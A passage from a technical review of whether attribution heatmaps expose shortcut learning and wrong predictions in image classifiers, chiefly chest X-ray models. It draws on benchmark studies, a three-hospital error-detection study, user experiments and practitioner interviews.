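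The evidence for such claims is often a handful of maps. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven attribution methods to a chest X-ray classifier and concluded that its predictions rest on relevant anatomy, not on confounders in the dataset. But the maps came from confirmed positive cases, so they can't show what a false positive's map looks like. *BrainFusionNet* (Ahad and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong predictions on brain scans and reported that the maps of misclassified scans often highlighted areas away from the tumour. Some of these errors were tumours that the model had labelled "no tumour". In those cases, a doctor who doesn't know where the tumour is would see healthy tissue highlighted, just as in a correct "no tumour" prediction.

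For heatmaps to warn of wrong predictions, they have to look visibly different for wrong predictions than for right ones, and the difference has to provide information beyond the model's confidence. Both conditions must also hold at new hospitals, where site-specific shortcuts like those Zech and DeGrave found can fail.

### How closely heatmaps match radiologists' marks

Earlier studies tested something simpler, whether the maps highlight the disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on X-rays in which experts had marked pneumothorax or pneumonia. They treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

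| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all the training marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mark is the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to spot wrong predictions. Yet on pneumonia it beat seven of the eight methods. The exception, XRAI, scores whole regions instead of single pixels, and its maps changed too little to pass the weight-randomisation check.

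Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design. For gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the similarity (SSIM) was below 0.5 for both diseases, and SmoothGrad scored only 0.18 on pneumothorax. This suggests that the similarity of 0.37 between maps from a faulty and a sound model in the hospital-tag experiments may not be unusual, although those experiments used different images and networks.

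Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays. A map scored a hit if its brightest pixel fell inside the first group's outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the second group's. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

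For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model's AUROC was 0.969 but the hit rate was only 36%. *PulmoSight-XAI* reports a similar AUROC for these devices and presents maps that highlight the hardware to confirm what its model has learned, but a model with a low hit rate can also produce a few good maps.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a low hit rate can mean either that the model relies on the wrong area and the map correctly shows this, or that the model is sound and the map is wrong. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed that two models can be equally accurate on familiar data while their maps highlight different places. They fine-tuned one network to move its Grad-CAM maps towards the radiologists' outlines and another to move them away. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central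 part of the chest, around the heart), the hit rate was 93% for the first and 0% for the second, but both had an AUROC of 0.87.

These studies don't directly test whether heatmaps can warn of wrong predictions. The main comparison with radiologists used only findings that the model had correctly reported, so it doesn't show whether heatmaps look worse when the model reports a finding incorrectly.

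### Better generalisation without better maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found evidence that training a model to work better on new data does not necessarily improve its maps. They had started from the assumption that it would, as it should if plausible maps indicate a sound model.

One pneumonia dataset contained a deliberately planted shortcut. In training, 90% of the positive X-rays were taken from one view, such as with the beam passing through the chest from front to back. In the test data, most positives came from the opposite view. An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the view now pointed to the wrong answer.

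The researchers then tried several ways to make the network ignore everything outside the radiologists' boxes. One method, ActDiff, penalises the network if its internal features change when the pixels outside the box are scrambled. It raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the overlap between the integrated-gradients maps and the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Another, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the box and produced the best overlap (0.08), but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

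The overlaps were so low that small differences between them mean little. A second experiment, in which the shortcut was the hospital, gave more mixed results. Both methods improved the maps considerably but raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73 and 0.74. Simply training on images with scrambled edges gave the highest average AUROC, 0.77, but changed the maps little.

On artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, accuracy and map quality did improve together. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation in real X-rays may not always have a specific location in the image. Their methods also could not remove a misleading cue inside the marked area. They caution that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data were large. Their results show that generalisation can improve without better maps, but they don't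 rule out a link between the two.

### 303,768 decisions at three sites

A later study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), directly tested whether heatmaps can warn of wrong predictions. It trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model.

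A reliable warning of wrong predictions would have been valuable, because between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false positives, depending on the model and site. The mix of errors also changed between hospitals. The convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, because the threshold set on NIH data did not suit its scores at Stanford.

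To turn each heatmap into a number, they calculated its anatomical enrichment:

E = (attribution inside the chest region / total attribution) ÷ (area of the chest region / area of the image)

If the chest region covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives an E of 1. Dividing by the region's area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

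The maps located findings poorly, as in the earlier studies. On 520 findings from Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. A separate group of radiologists managed 88.8%.

The researchers then tested whether enrichment could separate correct flags from wrong ones. They compared it with the decision margin, which is how far the model's score is above the threshold for reporting a finding. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

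| Site | Convolutional network: enrichment | Convolutional network: margin | Transformer: enrichment | Transformer: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Enrichment was close to chance everywhere except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. The margin is a modest signal, but it is hard to beat. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced ones consistently outperformed the model's ordinary output probability.

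A weak signal can still help if it adds new information, so Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the margin and the agreement between the model's predictions on the X-ray and on its mirror image. They fitted it with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied it to the other half and to the new hospitals. Enrichment never improved the detector by a useful amount, and the confidence intervals rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. For the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, enrichment lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

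In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly increased the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Why the signal reversed

The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once the detector accounted for the margin and the mirrored copy, so it learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, high enrichment was a sign of a correct flag. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change, so the choice of Grad-CAM doesn't explain it.

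Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings explains much of the reversal. At the NIH, the median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.51 for pneumothorax, presumably because the heart is in the middle of the chest and a pneumothorax is often at the edge. If flags for enlarged hearts are mostly right at one hospital and mostly wrong at another, enrichment will seem to predict correctness at the first and error at the second, even if it can't distinguish correct flags for enlarged hearts from wrong ones.

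The results for individual findings support this explanation. The convolutional network's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Differences in labelling may also have contributed. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label, but software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the NIH "false" positives were probably real findings.

Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the direction but still produced no clear improvement for flags. It helped with missed findings in some cases, raising the transformer's AUROC at Stanford by 0.052. At Stanford, the convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives, the opposite of what a doctor might expect. This was because many missed findings were near misses, with strong evidence just below the threshold.

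False positives look plausible for a related reason. A model confidently flags a disease only when it finds strong evidence for it, usually in the chest. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three models on the Hanoi collection. When a model named the wrong disease, its map often highlighted a real abnormality. Such a map would reassure a doctor who checks only whether it marks something abnormal. The study used a single dataset, so it can't show what happens when a model moves to a new hospital.

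### What the enrichment test leaves out

Enrichment is much cruder than a radiologist's judgement. The chest region contains nearly all of the radiologists' marks, but also both lungs and the heart, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the disease. A radiologist might notice when a map for fluid in the lower chest highlights the top of a lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers. The randomised study they cite, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model, tested a different kind of warning.

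The enrichment score also stays high when the shortcut is inside the chest. *CLARiTy* (2025) cites work by Baltruschat and colleagues in which Grad-CAM revealed that a network associated chest drains with pneumothorax. The enrichment score would count attribution on the drain as correctly placed, but a radiologist who saw the drain highlighted could recognise the problem.

The study also measured errors of every kind, and nobody knows how many came from shortcuts. A shortcut produces many correct predictions at the hospital that supplied the training data, which is why the model learns it. In the horse example, the tagged images did show horses, so an alarm that sounded whenever a heatmap highlighted the tag would have sounded mostly on correct predictions. It would have looked useless by the study's measure, although it had found a serious fault.

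### Alarms for one patient and audits of a dataset

A dataset audit aims to find such a fault by looking for patterns across many heatmaps. It doesn't need to identify the wrong predictions, whereas a per-case alarm has to be right about each patient. Once an audit has exposed a copyright tag, the developer can remove it from the data and retrain the model.

An audit can also use a signal that is much too weak for an alarm. Suppose a map score follows a bell curve in each of two groups of X-rays, and the group averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUROC for telling which group a single map came from is then only about 0.53. But with 2,000 maps in each group, the averages differ by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* reports that combined maps can reveal a model's reliance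 on backgrounds or watermarks even when its accuracy on unfamiliar data hardly changes.

In the three-site study, the maps changed from one hospital to another. For the convolutional network, enrichment was lower at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare, and lower in Hanoi for four of ten. A hospital that tracked average enrichment could notice a change, but it could not conclude that the model had got worse, because the network's average AUROC for detecting disease fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The Hanoi comparison covered a different set of findings, and cleaner labels probably helped. To find out whether the model had got worse, the hospital would need its own labelled X-rays, which Chapagai and colleagues recommend using to reset the model's thresholds and confidence scores.

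## Experiments with people asked to judge faulty models

An accurate heatmap helps stop a faulty model only if someone notices the suspicious cue, works out what it means and acts on it. If seven in ten people succeed at each step, only about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%) will complete all three.

After seeing explanations, most of the students in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues recognized that the model might be using snow to classify the images. Later experiments used harder tasks, usually with a comparison group, and found much weaker effects.

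### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds of dog at a time, with a model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

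The shortcut model was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas. Participants also judged a sound model, a model trained on random labels, a model whose last layer no longer had its trained weights, and a sound model tested on breeds absent from its training data.

| Heatmap | Sound model: median (mean) | Shortcut model: median (mean) |
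|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the attributions. That seems too harsh for gradients and SmoothGrad, two of the three methods. With either one, the typical tester would have recommended selling the sound model but not the one with the shortcut. With integrated gradients, testers rated the shortcut model slightly higher than the sound one. Ratings of the shortcut model also varied widely, and some testers recommended it.

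Most people explained their judgment of the shortcut model by saying that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, while for the other faults they mainly cited wrong predictions. The model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, but a tester who knows dogs could reject it without looking at a heatmap.

A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that participants could choose only one reason for their judgment. A wrong label is more obvious than an odd heatmap, so someone who used both would probably have chosen the label. This weakens the evidence that people ignored the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a field they know nothing about.

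The study also had no group without heatmaps. The researchers showed the shortcut model's results on pictures with the planted backgrounds, so a tester might have become suspicious just from seeing a chihuahua in the sky.

### Warning people about possible shortcuts

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5, using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores or influential training pictures. The study also added a group that saw only predictions. The researchers warned one of two randomly chosen groups about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

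| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: shortcut model | Warning: sound model | Warning: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group using TCAV rejected the shortcut model, and only when warned, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV reports a score for each named concept, so a person who knows which cue to worry about can look up its score.

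SmoothGrad users gave the shortcut model a 3, whether or not they had a warning, while people without explanations gave it a 4. How much this difference matters depends on how a company uses the ratings. If it releases a model only when the typical tester gives it at least a 4, SmoothGrad would have led to the right decision on both models. If it releases any model that testers don't reject, it would still have released the shortcut model.

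The ratings of the sound model matter too, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of every model is no help. Influential training pictures lowered the unwarned group's rating of the shortcut model to 3, but lowered the rating of the sound model by the same amount. SmoothGrad left the sound model at 4. Among people who had been warned, the gap between the two models was one point for both SmoothGrad and TCAV. TCAV users rejected the shortcut model partly because they rated both models more strictly.

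Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though. If 51 of 100 people answer 4 and 49 answer 3, the median is 4, but two people switching from 4 to 3 would lower it to 3. The SmoothGrad result was statistically significant for people without a warning but not for those with one. This result is reasonable evidence that heatmaps made people more doubtful, but weak evidence that they would have stopped the model.

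### Predicting what the model will do

Other researchers tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict a model's output. Someone who has worked out that a classifier relies on snow should be able to predict how it will classify a husky in snow.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, and half of them also saw LRP heatmaps for those 12. Nobody saw a heatmap for the picture they were judging.

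People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without them and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Heatmaps did not make people more confident. Participants generally overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only 42.9% of the pictures.

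Participants did worst on the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of the cases where it missed one. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake, which fits the overall figures if these are the scores of participants who saw heatmaps. If so, heatmaps raised the score on missed animals from about 30% to 44%, helped slightly with the other mistakes and made almost no difference to the successes. They would then have helped most where participants did worst, although participants who saw them still predicted fewer than half of the mistakes correctly. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these categories.

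The heatmaps also changed what people looked for. When participants listed features the network might be using, 84% of the features named by people with heatmaps were things a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for people without them. People with heatmaps mentioned the background and colour less often. This could be harmful if the real shortcut is blur or lighting, which heatmaps show poorly.

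In a different test, heatmaps made people worse at predicting a network's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers pictures that a network had misclassified, along with the correct label. The workers had to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. Some also saw five heatmaps made with three methods. In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps were right 73% of the time and those without them 81%. In the second, both groups saw the same 200 pictures and nobody could be in both groups. Workers with heatmaps were right 63% of the time and those without them 73%.

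The drop was larger for mistakes that probably came from learned correlations, such as predicting a shower curtain because the picture showed a bathroom. In the second experiment, heatmaps lowered the score on these pictures from 59% to 41%. These mistakes are the closest to shortcut learning, but the category contained only 18 pictures.

The design may have favoured people without heatmaps. The four other options were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a worker who saw a bathroom could often pick "shower curtain" because it was the only option that made sense. Some heatmaps blacked out up to 80% of the picture, which may have drawn attention away from the setting. Shen and Huang also acknowledge that showing all the heatmaps together could have made each less useful.

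*Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable To A Human?* (Parikh, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018) found that explanations did not help people predict the answers or failures of a system that answers questions about pictures. Approaches that treated the system as a black box did help.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these prediction studies, had more positive results. It tested 1,150 people on three tasks. Attribution methods helped people predict the outputs of a biased husky-and-wolf classifier and a leaf classifier, but not a network's failures on ImageNet. A simple, consistent rule may be easier to learn from heatmaps than the varied reasons a large network fails.

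### Deciding whether to follow a prediction

Even people who understand a heatmap may not act on it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this by asking 1,058 people to guess a person's age from a photograph. Most groups saw a good model's prediction, and some also saw heatmaps. These came from the good model, from a program that highlighted random areas near the edge of the picture, or from a second model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, which the researchers had deliberately linked to age.

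| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the good model's heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the shortcut model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's predictions helped people, but none of the heatmaps made a statistically significant difference to their accuracy or to how closely they followed the model. People rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were on a scale of 1 to 7, giving the good heatmaps 5.37 and the random ones 4.71. Some participants noticed the problem, including one who said the model did a poor job of recognising faces but who went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

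It was sensible to trust the predictions despite strange heatmaps, because they always came from the good model and anyone who distrusted them would probably have guessed worse. The experiment shows that odd heatmaps don't reliably alarm people, but it didn't test whether heatmaps would protect them from a bad model. A moderate effect also remains possible, since the confidence interval includes random heatmaps moving people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's prediction.

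In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to accept or reject a network's label for a picture. Everyone saw the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. Extremal perturbation, one of the two attribution methods, searches for the small area that best supports the prediction. A third heatmap came from software that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network. The table shows the average share of correct decisions, including those on pictures the researchers had altered to fool the network.

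| Explanation | Everyday pictures (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On unaltered everyday pictures, heatmaps looked more useful. With results weighted to match the full dataset, people with confidence scores alone were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the heatmap made without the classifier also helped, so at least some of the benefit may have come from drawing people's eyes to the object.

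The study also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing an attribution method by how well its heatmaps match a box around the object. Nguyen and colleagues scored each heatmap this way, including by whether its brightest point fell inside the box, and the scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy. If the same is true of X-rays, a method whose brightest point falls inside radiologists' outlines more often won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

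Showing people more information about a model can even make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights had everything they needed to calculate attributions for each prediction.

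The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights could have spotted this, but in both of the first two experiments they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who saw no weights. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature version were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at correcting its mistakes.

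Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, they pointed out unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Both changes are easy to make and don't require a better explanation.

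*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the most realistic test of a biased model. It randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without heatmaps on the chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from a model deliberately biased, for example, to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia.

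| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without a model |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible. Even with heatmaps, clinicians did clearly worse with the biased model than with no model.

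### How much the objections matter

Many of these participants were lay people, while attribution methods are tools for developers. However, the problem persisted in the studies that included people with relevant expertise. Jabbour and colleagues tested practising clinicians, and most of the 2020 testers had experience with machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM made 68.0% correct decisions, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar training pictures, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. None of the experts had built the model they were judging, and none of these experiments tested people who knew the model and the attribution method as well as the researchers who found the copyright tag.

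A related problem is that participants received little training. Nguyen and colleagues gave people five practice questions, and Chu and colleagues gave them a brief guide to reading heatmaps. Chu and colleagues accept that extensive training might change their results, but they cite earlier work on another task, where training did not improve performance when people could also see the model's predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last days or weeks. Such studies could show whether people learn what a particular model's heatmaps normally look like, which they would need to know to recognise an abnormal one.

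Some of the tasks are also artificial. For example, people do not normally debug a classifier by guessing its wrong answer from five options. Most of the experiments did not involve a model with a known shortcut, so they are indirect evidence about finding shortcuts. The two studies by Adebayo and colleagues deserve more weight on that question. However, more realistic tasks have not consistently produced better results. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with peer reviewers.

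Attributions may help people less with images than with other kinds of data. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attributions helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, spot fake reviews and predict patients' risk of low blood oxygen from their records. But better scores don't always mean better judgement. In one of the text studies, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved results by making people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

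The most serious objection is that participants mostly had to judge models from fixed pictures. They could not crop out a suspicious background, paste it behind another dog and run the model again. The students in the film-review experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues could try their own texts, but all of them had explanations. A better experiment would let all participants edit inputs, give heatmaps to only half, and count how many unknown shortcuts each group finds in the same time.

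## Interviews and surveys: how practitioners debug with attribution tools

Most participants in those experiments judged an unfamiliar model from fixed pictures, but developers at work can edit inputs, retrain the model and ask a colleague who knows the data. Interviews and observation show how developers use these options, although most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022.

### Who uses the tools

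Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described tools in use or under study. Feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, was the most common type of explanation. Engineers checking their own models were the most common readers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. None of the eight example uses listed in the paper was for the people affected by the model's decisions.

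Engineers mostly treated attributions as a sanity check. At banks and lenders served by one company, risk analysts review Shapley values before launch to check that the model uses the features a person would. This review can catch an absurd feature, but it might miss the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, since a doctor would also consider asthma.

Another company found a natural shortcut. It had trained one network to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks, using the same data with different labels. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, and the cheek detector focused on the mouth. The case is a useful addition to the published ones because the engineers were using the tools for their own product. They also knew the detector should focus on the cheeks, which made the problem easier to recognise.

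The same company could review heatmaps for one video at a time but not for 100 million frames. Its vice president of AI said combining heatmaps across videos gave little information. The company considered clustering the heatmaps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label the clusters.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). They distinguish the people who build a model from "model breakers", such as domain experts and auditors, who look for problems in it. Builders often checked cases where they knew what the model should do. Many had tried LIME or SHAP on single predictions but were often uneasy about the results. One found LIME "highly volatile" and SHAP more consistent, though not necessarily good enough.

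Another practitioner learned more from the fifth and sixth most important features than from the top ones, which were usually obvious. This habit is sensible because the feature behind a wrong rule can rank low. Many practitioners also considered it essential to compare several versions of a model, but they had no established method or common tools for it.

Both studies recruited partly through existing contacts, and neither counted how many faults the tools exposed or missed. They are good evidence of what people use attributions for, but not of how well the tools work.

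We can't tell from these interviews whether teams have since moved to subgroup tests, internal probes or AI assistants. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of news-recommendation engineers, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the finding that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging and development. Researchers have published newer methods, such as Ravuru and Srivastava's use of a language model to propose text shortcuts, but that doesn't mean companies have adopted them.

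### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people at a large technology company use attribution tools on a faulty model. The model predicted from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had plots from a generalized additive model, and five had SHAP plots for a model made of decision trees. The researchers had first interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built those problems into the exercise.

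| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Divided weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
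| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. The two they noticed most often did not require them to spot a fault in the data. They noticed the other four in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%).

The scoring was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted. The questions also directed people to the affected features, for instance by asking how age related to income. Developers without such hints would probably find fewer faults. Everyone had a tool, so the study can't show whether the plots helped.

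The age fault should have been easy to see. If 4,000 people were spread evenly over 40 ages and a quarter of them were high earners, each age would have 25 high earners and 75 others. Changing the age of a random 10% of the high earners to 38 would raise the share of high earners at that age from 25% to about 62%. This kind of change made the model's predictions spike at 38.

Some participants saw the spike and explained it away. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. This check could not have exposed the fault, because it used the same altered data as the model.

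Some participants trusted the tools because they were well known. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed there was a reason such a popular tool showed them. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the plots. But they were not significantly less willing to deploy the model or significantly more likely to express suspicion. Only 18.3% of all respondents gave the model a low rating for deployment.

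Few people understood the plots in detail. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on a plot explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% could for each of the other two kinds of plot. People with more machine learning experience tended to be less confident in the model, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). The survey gave people a fixed set of results to read, whereas a developer at work could have investigated the records of 38-year-olds.

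### A bird classifier with a cactus problem

Computer-vision practitioners did better in a study that gave them more kinds of explanation. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) asked 18 people to spend an hour checking a classifier of ten bird species. The interface provided SmoothGrad maps, a table of which species the model confused, and expert notes on each bird. It also listed the features that crowd workers named in the highlighted areas, and let users search for pictures containing a given feature.

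The researchers had planted several faults through their choice of pictures:

- A cactus appeared in every training picture of a gila woodpecker and in no other training pictures. Some test pictures of this species had no cactus, so the shortcut caused visible errors.
- Water accompanied hooded mergansers in both the training and test pictures, so the model could identify them correctly for the wrong reason.
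- The training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed the red males, so the model had trouble with the yellow females.

Participants got one point for finding a fault and a suitable correction, or half a point for the fault alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and experienced people found up to seven faults. The published charts leave out three people with extensive computer-vision experience who each found fewer than two faults, and it is unclear whether the average includes them. Some people with little computer-vision experience did not know where to start and found one fault or none.

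Most people began with the model's errors. They looked for correct predictions made for the wrong reason only when the researchers prompted them, although some found such cases by accident. This is a serious omission because shortcuts often produce correct predictions. Some people assumed that any feature highlighted in a correct prediction was relevant.

One participant looked at a few pictures, decided that the model relied too much on colour, and then looked at more species to confirm this. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The participant was broadly right, but did not work out which colours caused problems for which species, and did not look for other faults.

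Some participants attributed every problem to the data and never considered the model's design or training settings, perhaps partly because the interface displayed so much of the data. Only two people asked how the software had produced the heatmaps. Four reasonably questioned whether the lists of features reflected what the model used, since a highlighted wing could mean that the model used its colour, texture or shape.

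Balayn and colleagues think the variety of explanations encouraged people to check their ideas, which most people in their earlier interviews had not done. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. The average of 3.5 also overstates what these practitioners would have found alone, because the researchers directed everyone to four specific failures later in the session.

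### When two methods disagree

Practitioners often run more than one attribution method and must then decide what to do when the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. When comparing results, they mainly looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

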